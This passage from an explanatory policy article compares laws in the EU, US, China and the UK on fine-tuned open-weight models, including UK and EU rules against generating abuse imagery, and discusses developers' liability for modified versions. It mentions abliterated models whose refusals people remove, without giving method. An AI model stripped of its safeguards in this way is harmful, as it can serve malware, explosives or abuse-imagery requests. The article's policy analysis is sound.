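| EU ban on sexual abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate imagery | Providers and users of AI systems | Sometimes |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Developers of leading models, voluntarily | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use over 10²⁶ operations | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | No |
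| China's draft export controls | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | Rarely |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill | Anyone who makes or adapts an image generator for child abuse | Yes, if that is its purpose |

According to CTC Sentinel, the American executive order gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Such a review could influence whether a company publishes its weights, but it doesn't affect what strangers do with them later.

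California and New York use size to decide which developers to regulate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Its computing threshold is about 24 million times what the volunteer in the earlier example used. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The laws' main effect on fine-tuning is probably that they could make developers plan for modified versions when assessing their own models.

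China's draft export controls of October 2026 would cover certain models, agents and computing technology. They exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for other open-source exports, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The controls would therefore seldom affect fine-tuning of a published Qwen model. But they could reduce the supply of new models to modify if the government refused or delayed a licence for a first release.

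Laws on sexual imagery, by contrast, depend on what a system produces or what someone made it for. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a provider can break the law without intending such use if the output is reasonably foreseeable, people can reproduce it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using the system to generate such material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

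The condition about technical modification matters for open-weight models. If an image model produces abuse material only after someone else has fine-tuned it, the original developer has a good argument that the modification was significant. A company that puts the fine-tuned version into an online service cannot make that argument. The AI Act may not cover a hobbyist who gives away an adapter, because it applies to systems supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

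The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, avoids that difficulty. The bill makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or file for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence applies regardless of how much computing the person used or whether they made any money. This approach works because no lawful user needs a model made for that purpose. A similar law about models that answer questions on malware or explosives would be much harder to write.

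### Proposals and objections

According to WXXI News, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, and Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that he found it frightening how readily available such software was.

Open-source developers object most strongly to making the original developer responsible for other people's changes. California nearly did so in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused critical harm. The original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers can't predict every use of a modified model and would stop publishing their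 work. Her objection is reasonable, since a developer can't supervise thousands of strangers, but it applies less well to a duty to test the model in advance, because developers already know that people will remove the refusals.

Hadley favors placing duties on hosts, but this could lead companies to delete too much to protect themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* says it can be difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones once weights are public, according to WXXI News. If hobbyists moved to sites that keep no records and ignore complaints, researchers would also lose the data that made a census of these models possible.

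Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model could claim that it is protected speech, as civil liberties lawyers have argued about source code. In the 1990s, the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the mathematician Daniel Bernstein when he challenged American export controls on encryption software. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. The claim would be harder to win for a model, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas, while nobody can read billions of weights. A law against building a model to commit a particular crime would be easier to defend in court than a general ban on publishing models that don't refuse harmful requests.
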